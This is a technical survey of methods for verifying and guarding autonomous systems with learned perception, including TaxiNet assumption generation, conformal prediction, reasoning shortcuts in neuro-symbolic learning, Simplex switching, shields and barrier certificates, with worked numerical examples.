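Verifying a pedestrian detector requires a specification that covers every image with a pedestrian in it, but nobody can define that set of pixel arrays. Xie, Kersting and Neider point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that such a definition would itself be a detector, so nobody would need to train a network. Labelled photographs are only examples from the set. A proof of local robustness covers small changes to one photograph, but not different lighting or new skid marks on a runway.

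Safety requirements, however, usually concern positions and distances rather than pixels, so researchers have been able to prove useful properties of systems with cameras without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

### Which errors matter?

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe if the network satisfies some assumption. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the weakest such assumption, so the system is safe if and only if its perception component satisfies it.

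The example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the line, and a hand-written controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The simplest version of the model divides position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right. The analysis leaves out the camera and the network and allows any of the nine possible estimates at any time. A program finds every sequence that leads to a violation, works back to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbids the harmful values at that point.

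Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, so it has to turn left immediately. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one, "right and pointing straight ahead", and "centre and pointing right". The other six are dangerous. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight ahead, it can safely continue or turn left, and six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

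The team also ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to measure its errors. When the aircraft was on the right, one version of the network placed it in the centre 39.8% of the time. When the aircraft was pointing right, the estimated heading was correct 51.6% of the time. If errors in position and heading are independent, as they are in the team's model, about 26% of the estimates for an aircraft on the right and pointing right are dangerous. This network therefore doesn't satisfy the assumption.

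Engineers can still enforce the assumption with a monitor that stops the aircraft when an estimate violates it. The monitor has no access to the true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a stricter assumption that involves only the estimates. For example, if an estimate makes the aircraft turn right from the centre, the next one must make it turn left. A model checker confirmed that the model with this monitor never violates either requirement. But the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. Stopping also has to be safe, as it often is on a taxiway but not in the air.

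The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation. With 303 possible estimates, the program produced an assumption with 301 states in about 82 seconds. The result depends on the model of the controller and the aircraft, which moves in discrete steps.

### From error rates to a probability of failure

If a perceiver sometimes makes dangerous errors, engineers can ask how often the whole system will fail. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, divide the possible states into small regions and measure how often each estimate occurs in each region. They turn these measurements into ranges, because a finite sample can't determine an exact rate. If a network makes no errors on 200 images, for example, its true error rate could still be about 1.5% at 95% confidence. A model checker then calculates the lowest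 probability of success that the ranges allow. The result has the form

Pr[Pr(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is over new runs, and the outer one is over the datasets the team could have collected. With α = 0.05, the calculated limit 1 − β is correct for at least 95% of those datasets.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. With 200 estimates in each of 576 regions, the proven minimum probability of success ranged from 0.69 for the most distant starting point to 0.84 for the closest. In a related test the proven minimum was 0.58, but the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each of four trials under familiar conditions. The minimum is low partly because the model checker assumes the worst permitted error rates throughout a run. In a separate comparison, reducing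 the width of the regions from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the minimum from 0.036 to 0.9998.

The team's other test used images of a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. A network estimated its position, while the controller received the car's exact speed. The proven probability of success was 0.9991 for two starting states, but in both states the car was already near the goal and moving at or close to top speed.

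Peper and colleagues also check whether the measurements still apply in a new environment. They collect data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. For the agent with the target, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 under familiar conditions. When the team added a large constant error to the estimates, the probability fell to 0 in all ten trials, and the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. The team left out smaller shifts because it couldn't tell whether they fell outside the model, so the method might miss a gradual change. The reported probability is a median over the regions, but the guarantee for the whole system requires the error rates in every region to lie within the old ranges.

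### Combining sensor guarantees with simulation

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument. Its main example is a car that brakes automatically behind another vehicle. The car uses the median of three distance readings, from radar, a laser and a camera with a learned perceiver. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow.

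If both conditions hold, the camera can't make the median inaccurate. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the radar and laser readings are 19 and 21, a camera reading of 100 gives a median of 21, and a reading of 0 gives a median of 19. The team proved this property of the median in Lean. The proof covers 35% of the simulated scenarios, so the team could spend all its testing time on the other 65%.

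After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver gave a probability of at least 94.59% that the car keeps a safe distance, at 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole car for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. For a drone that flies along a wall, the bound was 99.81% instead of 99.61%, at 99.9% confidence. The proofs covered 53% of the drone's scenarios.

ScenicProver combines two parts by adding their failure probabilities and multiplying their confidence levels, provided the evidence for each is independent. The team assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%, so more testing of the sensors could not raise the result for the car above 99%. The result of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one in 18 scenarios.

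The sensor guarantees are also assumptions. In the example, a simulated camera adds a little random noise to the true distance instead of processing real images. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. This is a serious gap because a learned perceiver's errors in unusual scenes are the hardest thing to simulate.

### Using another network as the specification

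Another way to fill the gap is to train a second network, g, to recognise the thing that the specification mentions. If f controls a car, engineers can then write

if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate",

and a verifier can check this for every image x, treating f and g as one larger network.

The value of such a proof depends on how accurate g is. Suppose the verifier proves the property, and g misses 2% of real stop signs. The controller can fail to brake for a real sign only if g misses that sign too, so it fails for at most 2% of them. Engineers could have estimated the controller's failure rate directly from the same photographs, so the proof helps most when somebody has tested g much more thoroughly than they can test each controller. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. They also recommend training g on different data from the controller,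 so that it doesn't share the controller's systematic errors.

False detections cause the opposite problem. If g detects a stop sign in random noise, a good controller that ignores the noise will fail the check, while a useless one that always brakes would pass.

The team modified the verifier Marabou and tried 2,200 tasks with small networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs. One property required the classifier to return a given class whenever a specification network detected that class. For the digits, the verifier found counterexamples to every property it tested, except in one task that timed out. For the traffic signs, it proved the property described above for every classifier. But the team believes these proofs are vacuous, because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels and the specification network never detected the right sign. An "if–then" statement is true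 whenever its "if" part is false. Engineers can guard against this by using the verifier to find an image that the specification network recognises, and by checking that the network also recognises real photographs.

A specification network can also exclude unrealistic images. The team had the verifier consider only images that an autoencoder could reconstruct closely. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually well only if the image resembles its training data. The resulting counterexamples looked much more like digits, while those from an ordinary check were mostly noise. The restriction makes counterexamples more useful to developers, but a proof no longer covers real images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

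### Putting a generated camera in front of the controller

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replace the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. The generator receives an aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for details such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. It outputs an 8-by-16-pixel image, which goes straight into the controller's network. Together, the generator and controller form a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

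With so few inputs, engineers can divide the input space into cells and follow the policy over many steps. The team proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. If none of them showed snow, the generator could not have learned what a snowy runway looks like.

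Katz and colleagues measure the coverage by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Small distances suggest good coverage, but the controller might still respond differently to the real image than to the generated one. Engineers could try to prove that the controller is safe for every image within that distance of a generated one, but this would be harder.

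A poor generator can make the proof easier but less meaningful, because a generator with a narrow range gives the controller fewer images to handle. The team had to replace its original generator with a simpler network that verifiers could handle, and one candidate showed signs of mode collapse, meaning it produced too little variety.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error limit that holds with a chosen probability, without any assumption about how the network works. Suppose engineers have 99 images with known distances that they didn't use in training. They run the network on each image and record the size of its error. If a new image comes from the same source, the network's error on it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

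In general, with n calibration images and a permitted failure probability δ, the limit is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than n, the data can't support any finite limit. A probability of 99.9% requires at least 999 images, and a failure probability of one in a million requires 999,999.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. The limit from one set of 99 images might cover 92% of new images, and the limit from another might cover 98%.

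The limit also applies to only one new image, while a car processes many as it approaches an obstacle. If the errors were independent, a 95% limit would fail at least once in 64% of approaches with 20 images each. Engineers can instead record 99 complete approaches, take the largest error from each, and use the 95th smallest of these as the limit. Every error in a new approach then stays within this limit with 95% probability. They could assume this limit in a proof about the brakes, and the car would stop safely whenever the limit held and the model of the brakes was correct.

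This reasoning fails if conditions change, because a new error is then no longer equally likely to take each place in the order. Suppose errors in clear weather follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so a limit of 1.96 metres covers 95% of them. If fog increases the standard deviation to 3 metres, the same limit covers only about 49%. Even changing the controller can matter, because the car may then approach obstacles differently and capture different images.

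An error limit that holds for most images can also fail often in a dangerous group of states. If 90% of the calibration images show nearby vehicles, a limit of 2 metres could hold for all of those and only half of the distant ones, and still hold for 95% of images overall. State-dependent bounds set separate limits for different states, such as 1 metre for nearby vehicles and 6 metres for distant ones. They can also make a proof easier, because engineers no longer have to assume the largest error everywhere. But each range needs enough calibration data of its own. In a proof, engineers can apply each limit to the true distances it covers, but the running car has only an estimate of the distance and might use the wrong limit.

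Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such bounds, and the conditions in which they apply, into the contract between the perceiver and the rest of the system. The contract would also require the perceiver to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high. The written parts could then respond to the uncertainty instead of treating every estimate as a fact.

### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | What engineers can conclude | What they have to assume about perception |
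|---|---|---|
| Weakest assumption with a monitor | The system never enters an unsafe state | Nothing, if stopping is always safe |
| Measured error rates | A run succeeds with at least a given probability | Error rates stay within the measured ranges |
| ScenicProver | The system meets its requirement with at least a given probability | Sensors meet their guarantees and the simulation is realistic |
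| Specification network | The controller responds whenever the second network detects the object | The second network detects the real objects |
| Generated camera images | The system is safe for every image the generator can produce | The generator can produce every image the camera will |
| Conformal prediction | Errors stay within a limit with a chosen probability | New data come from the same source as the calibration data |

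All the guarantees about the whole system also depend on a model of how it moves. Only the monitor's guarantee holds through any change in the weather, because its proof allows for every possible estimate. With the monitor, however, the system may stop so often that it is of little use. The other methods let the system keep running, but their guarantees can fail without any visible sign when conditions change.

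Engineers can combine the methods by using the weakest assumption to identify the harmful errors, then measuring how often those errors occur. In TaxiNet's case, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing straight, the measured rates imply that about 59% of estimates are wrong in position or heading, but only about 12% are dangerous. Requiring every estimate to be correct would therefore be far stricter than is necessary for safety.

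The perceivers in these closed-loop examples estimate only a few numbers, such as a distance or an angle. A car in a city needs a list of objects whose length can change from moment to moment. A limit on the error in a pedestrian's estimated distance doesn't help if the pedestrian is missing from the list, so engineers would also need a limit on how often the perceiver misses someone, and for how long.

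## Do the learned symbols mean what the logic takes them to mean?

To measure a perceiver's errors, engineers need images labelled with the right answers. Developers of neuro-symbolic systems often have only the final decision for each image, such as whether a human driver stopped, because labelling every object would cost far more. They connect a network to written rules and train it until the rules produce the right decisions from the symbols it outputs. The symbols have names such as "pedestrian", but this training doesn't ensure that the names match what is in the image.

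A system can therefore make accurate decisions that obey its rules while its symbols mean something other than their names suggest. This problem is called a reasoning shortcut, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on it.

### A pedestrian and a red light

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. A network takes the camera image and outputs yes or no for each symbol, "pedestrian" and "red light". Developers train it only on the labels "stop" and "go". If the network outputs "red light" for every pedestrian and "pedestrian" for every red light, the car makes the right decision every time, because the rule treats the two symbols alike. More training images won't help, because the swapped network leads to the right decision on all of them.

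Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, whose rules also allow it to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. The ambulance reaches a crossing where the light is green and a pedestrian is in the road. The network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the rules let the ambulance go, and it drives toward the pedestrian. At an empty crossing with a red light, the network outputs a pedestrian, so the ambulance stops. Both errors occur even though the rules and the reasoning from them are correct.

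A network can also merge the two symbols by reporting one of them for both things and never reporting the other. Suppose the engineers test four networks on 100 images, of which 50 show neither thing, 30 only a red light, 10 only a pedestrian and 10 both:

| Network | Both symbols right | Right decisions in ordinary driving | Right decisions in an emergency | Drives at a pedestrian in an emergency |
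|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 of 20 |
| Swaps the symbols | 60 | 100 | 60 | 10 of 20 |
| Reports "red light" for both | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Reports "pedestrian" for both | 60 | 100 | 70 | 0 of 20 |

Ordinary driving doesn't distinguish these networks. Of the three faulty networks, the one with the most accurate symbols is also the most dangerous in the ambulance, because it never reports a pedestrian.

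### Counting the possible meanings

Let g be the true values of the symbols in an image, α(g) the values that the network reports, and β(c) the decision that the rules derive from reported values c. The mapping α is a shortcut if it differs from the intended one, α(g) = g, and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that satisfy this condition, minus one for the intended mapping.

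In the car's case, g has four possible values: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, or both. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must output it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so for each of these values the network can output any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts.

In general, if the training data include every combination of symbols, each decision multiplies the count by M^M, where M is the number of combinations that lead to that decision. With ten kinds of obstacle, any of which requires a stop, 1,023 combinations lead to "stop", and the count has more than 3,000 digits. If every combination led to a different decision, there would be no shortcuts.

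The number of shortcuts falls if the network can't learn every mapping. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a system that must decide whether two handwritten bits differ. If the network processes both bits together, 16 mappings fit the data and 15 of them are shortcuts. If it processes each bit separately with the same weights, the only remaining shortcut maps every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0.

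Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In their main example, a network has to assign the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to pictures of those four digits, using each value once. It learns from two rules:

- The picture of 0 and the picture of 3 add up to 3.
- The picture of 1 and the picture of 2 add up to 3.

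The network can give the picture of 0 any of the four values, which fixes the value for the picture of 3. Two values remain, and it can assign them to the other two pictures in either order. So 4 × 2 = 8 assignments satisfy the rules, and seven of them are shortcuts. One of the shortcuts swaps only 1 and 2.

Checking only for swaps between two values can miss some shortcuts. Suppose three pictures show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each value to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the network can label the pictures 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 without breaking any.

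A few labels may be enough to settle what the symbols mean. If each symbol has r possible values and there are k shortcuts, at least log_r(k + 1) labels are needed, rounded up. For the four digits, log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two labels are needed. Two are enough, because a label for the picture of 0 leaves two assignments, and adding a label for the picture of 1 leaves only the intended one. The clock example needs one label.

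Takemura and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Ruling out shortcuts is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, but the program took about half a second or less on each task they tried.

### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

Those tasks came from rsbench, a collection that Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 for studying reasoning shortcuts. The MNIST tasks use handwritten digits, CLE4EVR and Kandinsky test visual logic, and the two OIA tasks concern driving. For each task, the table gives the number of shortcuts and the number of network outputs that a simple repair program had to set to their intended values to remove all the shortcuts.

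| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each value once | Outputs fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 | Repair failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
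| SDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Repair failed |

For the digits, one or two labels are enough. For BDD-OIA, which uses dashcam images, the program had to fix every output, which amounts to labelling every concept. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak rules, but weak rules can't be the whole explanation, since fixing all 21 outputs would leave only the intended mapping.

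The program stopped counting at 10,000, so the true numbers for the rules it analysed could be far higher. But the team used only two to eight artificial examples for each task without digits, and a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts.

These counts show only which shortcuts a network could learn. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) measured the symbols that networks actually learned, using the F1 score, which penalises both false detections and missed ones. DeepProbLog, an established system that combines networks with probabilistic logic, scored 4% on the symbols in MNIST-EvenOdd and 25% on those in a Kandinsky task.

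A system can give correct answers even when its learned symbols are wrong. Suppose a system learns to add from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, getting both sums right despite misreading every digit.

### Remedies and what they cost

The car's 27 mappings make it possible to compare several remedies:

| Change to the training | Mappings left | What it requires |
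|---|---|---|
| Label both symbols in images with only a pedestrian | 9 | Annotators |
| Require the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols | 6 | A second network |
| Train on the ambulance's emergency decisions too | 4 | Recorded decisions for a second task |
| Label both symbols in all three stopping situations | 1 | Annotators for every combination |
| Use one network for the traffic light and another for the road | 1 | Locating both in every image |

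Labels are the most direct remedy, but a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of symbols and still get others wrong. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no symbol added. Developers could have a large pretrained model supply the labels, though Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can get even basic concepts wrong.

Prototypes make a small number of labels more useful. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, a network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes. Training on an unlabelled image then uses both the rules and the image's resemblance to labelled ones. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on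 the Kandinsky task.

The theory behind prototypes assumes that images form separate clusters by concept. This is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for street scenes, where a pedestrian may be half hidden behind a van. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report significant improvements on BDD-OIA. But in the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies that researchers had tested on BDD-OIA, including prototypes and ordinary concept labels, prevented every shortcut.

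Training on several tasks at once needs no labels for the symbols, but the tasks have to be chosen carefully. In the car's case, adding emergency decisions leaves four mappings, all of which map pedestrians correctly. They can still get the light wrong when a pedestrian is present, because that error doesn't affect either task.

The addition example shows how easily a second task can fail to rule out unintended readings. If the system must also decide whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Asking for the product instead of the comparison, as Marconato and colleagues suggest, also leaves an unintended reading, although they state that it doesn't. A system that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3 still gets both sums and both products right. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the intended reading.

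More varied examples of the same task can also rule out shortcuts. If developers add 5 + 5 = 10, the system has to read 5 correctly. Then 4 + 5 = 9 fixes the reading of 4, 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2. More varied examples don't help the car, because its 26 shortcuts already fit every combination.

A reconstruction loss penalises a network if a second network can't rebuild the image from its symbols. This prevents the network from using one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights, but it doesn't prevent the network from swapping their symbols, since swapped symbols carry the same information. Developers can sometimes correct a swap by comparing the symbols with a few labelled images and renaming them. Renaming can't fix a shared symbol, because the network doesn't distinguish the two things it stands for. Rebuilding a whole street scene is also very difficult.

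Networks can also satisfy a rule without using it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) studies a digit classifier that gets no labelled 6s. Instead, it gets the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down picture, but then it learns nothing about 6s. Takemura and Inoue tie each network output to a single logical statement, so that when a rule is broken, training corrects the output responsible. They report that this significantly reduced both this empty compliance and misread symbols, but they tested it only on variants of the handwritten digits.

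### Networks that report their doubts

If developers can't remove every shortcut, they can try to make the network uncertain about the affected symbols. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different shortcuts. For an image of a pedestrian, some might output "pedestrian" and others "red light". Both lead to "stop", so the average decision is still certain, but the average probability of a pedestrian may be only 50%. The networks all give the same label to green lights, because the rules allow only one interpretation of them. An ambulance could then stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above, say, 5%.

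A single network often can't represent this kind of doubt, because many systems treat the symbols as independent to make the calculations faster. If such a network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each, it also gives a 25% probability to neither being present, so the rules give "go" a 25% probability. Training penalises that, and the network can avoid the penalty by becoming confident in one of the symbols, even the wrong one. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that can represent dependencies between symbols. According to Marconato and colleagues, its confidence fits its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

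Developers can also use the uncertainty to decide which symbols people should label. In tests of bears, this required fewer labels than choosing symbols by an ordinary network's uncertainty, which tends to be low even for symbols with the wrong meaning.

### What a proof over the symbols covers

Suppose engineers prove that in an emergency the ambulance never drives on while the symbol "pedestrian" is true. The proof is valid for all four networks in the first table, including the one that would drive at every pedestrian. To conclude that the ambulance never drives on in an emergency when a pedestrian is present, the engineers must also establish that the symbol is true whenever a pedestrian is present. They can't establish this from the rules or from any number of correct decisions in ordinary driving.

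A specification network, which a verifier uses to define what counts as a pedestrian or a stop sign, can have the same fault. If its developers trained it only on final decisions and it swapped the symbols for pedestrians and red lights, a proof that a car brakes for every "pedestrian" would be a proof about red lights. A car whose network swaps these symbols will also give wrong explanations. When it stops for a pedestrian, it will record a red light as the reason, which could mislead an investigator.

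Testing the symbols can take much less work than preventing shortcuts. The swapped network gets 40 of the 100 images wrong, so the chance that a test on ten randomly chosen labelled images misses the fault is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A rare fault would take far more images to find. Developers without labels can train several networks on the same decisions and compare their symbols. If the symbols differ, at least one network has learned the wrong meaning, but networks that agree may still have learned the same shortcut.

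### Is a shortcut harmless while the task stays fixed?

Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts don't matter if users want only accurate decisions that obey the rules. With its original rule, for example, the car makes the right decision in every situation, whichever of the 27 mappings it learned. Păsăreanu and colleagues' weakest assumption is the least that perception must get right for the system to be safe. For the car, this means that the network reports at least one of the two symbols whenever at least one of the two things is present. Every shortcut satisfies that condition, so engineers could also prove the car safe on this assumption without giving the symbols any meaning.

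But shortcuts can fail even when the task stays the same, if the inputs change. The system that learned to add from two examples reads 2 + 4 as 4 + 3 and answers 7. The car avoided this problem only because its shortcuts work for every combination of symbols. Training will rarely cover every combination of 20 symbols, so good results on familiar data don't show that a system's shortcuts are harmless.

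Accepting the counter-view also means losing much of the benefit of symbols. Developers use written rules partly so that people can read the reasons for decisions and change a rule without retraining the network. If engineers later add a rule about stop signs and continue the training, the network may learn to report a stop sign as a red light, because both require the car to stop. Changing the rules can also change the weakest assumption. For the ambulance in an emergency, the network must report every pedestrian as a pedestrian, and engineers who tested it only for the original rule have no evidence that it does.

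## How is a learned part guarded while the system runs?

Engineers who can't prove that a learned part is safe can still limit what it does. They add a guard that checks the system's state or the learned part's proposed action while the system runs, and intervenes before the system breaks a rule. The monitor that stops a taxiing aircraft is one example. The engineers then need proofs about the guard and the physical system instead of the learned part. Zheng and colleagues call this separating capability from authority, because the learned part proposes actions but can act only while the guard allows it.

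### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A safe controller does less, but engineers can analyse it fully. A monitor switches control between them. Engineers first used this design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

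The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the safe controller can only brake. The car keeps its speed for 0.5 seconds before the brakes take effect, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop, so the guard brakes when the gap is 50 metres. If it checks the gap only ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, and the guard has to brake at any reading below 52 metres. Engineers can retrain the learned controller without repeating this proof, as long as the car can't exceed 20 metres per second.

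Nesti and colleagues built two such systems. One balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Four numbers describe its state x: two angles and the speeds at which they change. The team calculated a matrix P such that the safe controller should be able to recover from any state with

xᵀPx < 1.

The monitor checks this value every 2 milliseconds and switches to the safe controller when it reaches 1. The network gets control back only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum and it began to lose balance under the network's control, the safe controller restored its balance.

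The pendulum's guarantee is weaker than the design allows. A bad command could move the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one in a single step, so the monitor should check the predicted next state. The team left out this check because processor time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in experiments. They also tested the edge of the region by simulation, which can't rule out every error.

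The other system is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its network receives three distances from a laser scanner, while a separate program uses a camera to look for a QR code at the end of the course. The guard uses only the laser's distances, so errors in interpreting camera images can't affect it. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the guard limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stops it. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

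Guarding the rover had drawbacks. After a stop, a person had to confirm that the network could take over again. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so larger safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops, and the team made the zones smaller than a cautious design would have. The safe controller and its supporting software also needed two processor cores of their own.

### Blocking single actions

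A shield leaves the learned controller in charge and corrects only its unsafe actions. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted them to systems that learn by trial and error. Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield is computed in four steps:

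1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic. The part about closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), where G means "always" and each X means "one second later".
2. They write a rough model of the tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second.
3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states. The controller chooses the valve's setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows.
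4. The program finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule for ever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if it always leads to another of these states.

The resulting shield doesn't let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. When the level is very low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The program computed this shield in less than a second.

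Engineers can place a shield before the learned part, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice. A shield placed after the learned part also works with a finished policy whose weights nobody can inspect. In either position, the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that shields often improved learning. A simulated car learning to drive around a block learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the score. Each shield relied on a suitable model of its environment, which the researchers had to supply.

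### What guarding costs

Newer shields also account for chance by calculating the risk of each action and blocking those above a limit. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% kept violations rare and led to high rewards early in training. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava, so its reward was poor evidence of safety.

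The loss from shielding depends heavily on how much the engineers know about the risks. Suppose an agent has tried an action 50 times without an accident. The simplest estimate of the risk is 0, but at 95% confidence the true risk could be almost 6%. A shield with a 1% limit that uses the simple estimate will allow the action, while a cautious shield will block it until the agent has 299 tries without an accident. If the action is harmless, the system goes without the action's benefits until then.

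In the experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields that allowed for uncertainty in the data met their safety limits at every sample size, but reduced the agent's reward when data were scarce. With more data, their results came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. With shields based on simple estimates, the agent often earned high rewards but often fell short of the required safety level with small and medium samples.

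A shield can also help an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used four benchmarks, shielded methods generally had a better average result than unshielded methods over the worst 1% of outcomes. With larger datasets they performed as well as unshielded methods, so the shield didn't prevent the agent from learning nearly optimal behaviour on those benchmarks.

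### Barrier certificates

In control engineering, a barrier certificate is a function that proves a system safe for runs of any length. Its value is positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it can't go from positive to negative while the controller is running the system.

For the braking car with gap d and speed v, the engineers can use

B = d − v²/10.

This is the gap that will remain when the car has stopped. While the car brakes, d shrinks at a rate of v and v falls by 5 metres per second every second, so B changes at a rate of

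−v + (2v × 5)/10 = 0.

B therefore stays constant, and a car that starts to brake with a positive B never reaches the obstacle. The guard also has to allow for the half second before the brakes take effect. It can calculate d − 0.5v − v²/10 for the state that each proposed command would lead to, and reject the command if the result is negative. At 20 metres per second, the minimum gap is again 50 metres. A car that starts with exactly 50 metres stops with its bumper against the obstacle, so engineers would add a margin.

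On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. B then changes at a rate of −v + (2v × 2.5)/10 = −v/2, so it can fall below zero. The car needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. If the guard acts only when the gap is down to 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, although every step of the proof was correct.

Engineers could assume the weaker wet-road braking on every road, but the guard would then brake 40 metres too early on dry roads. They could also limit the car to 14.6 metres per second, at which 50 metres is enough to stop even on the wet road. Both choices reduce performance even when the road is dry. If they use a network to detect wet roads instead, the proof again depends on a perceiver.

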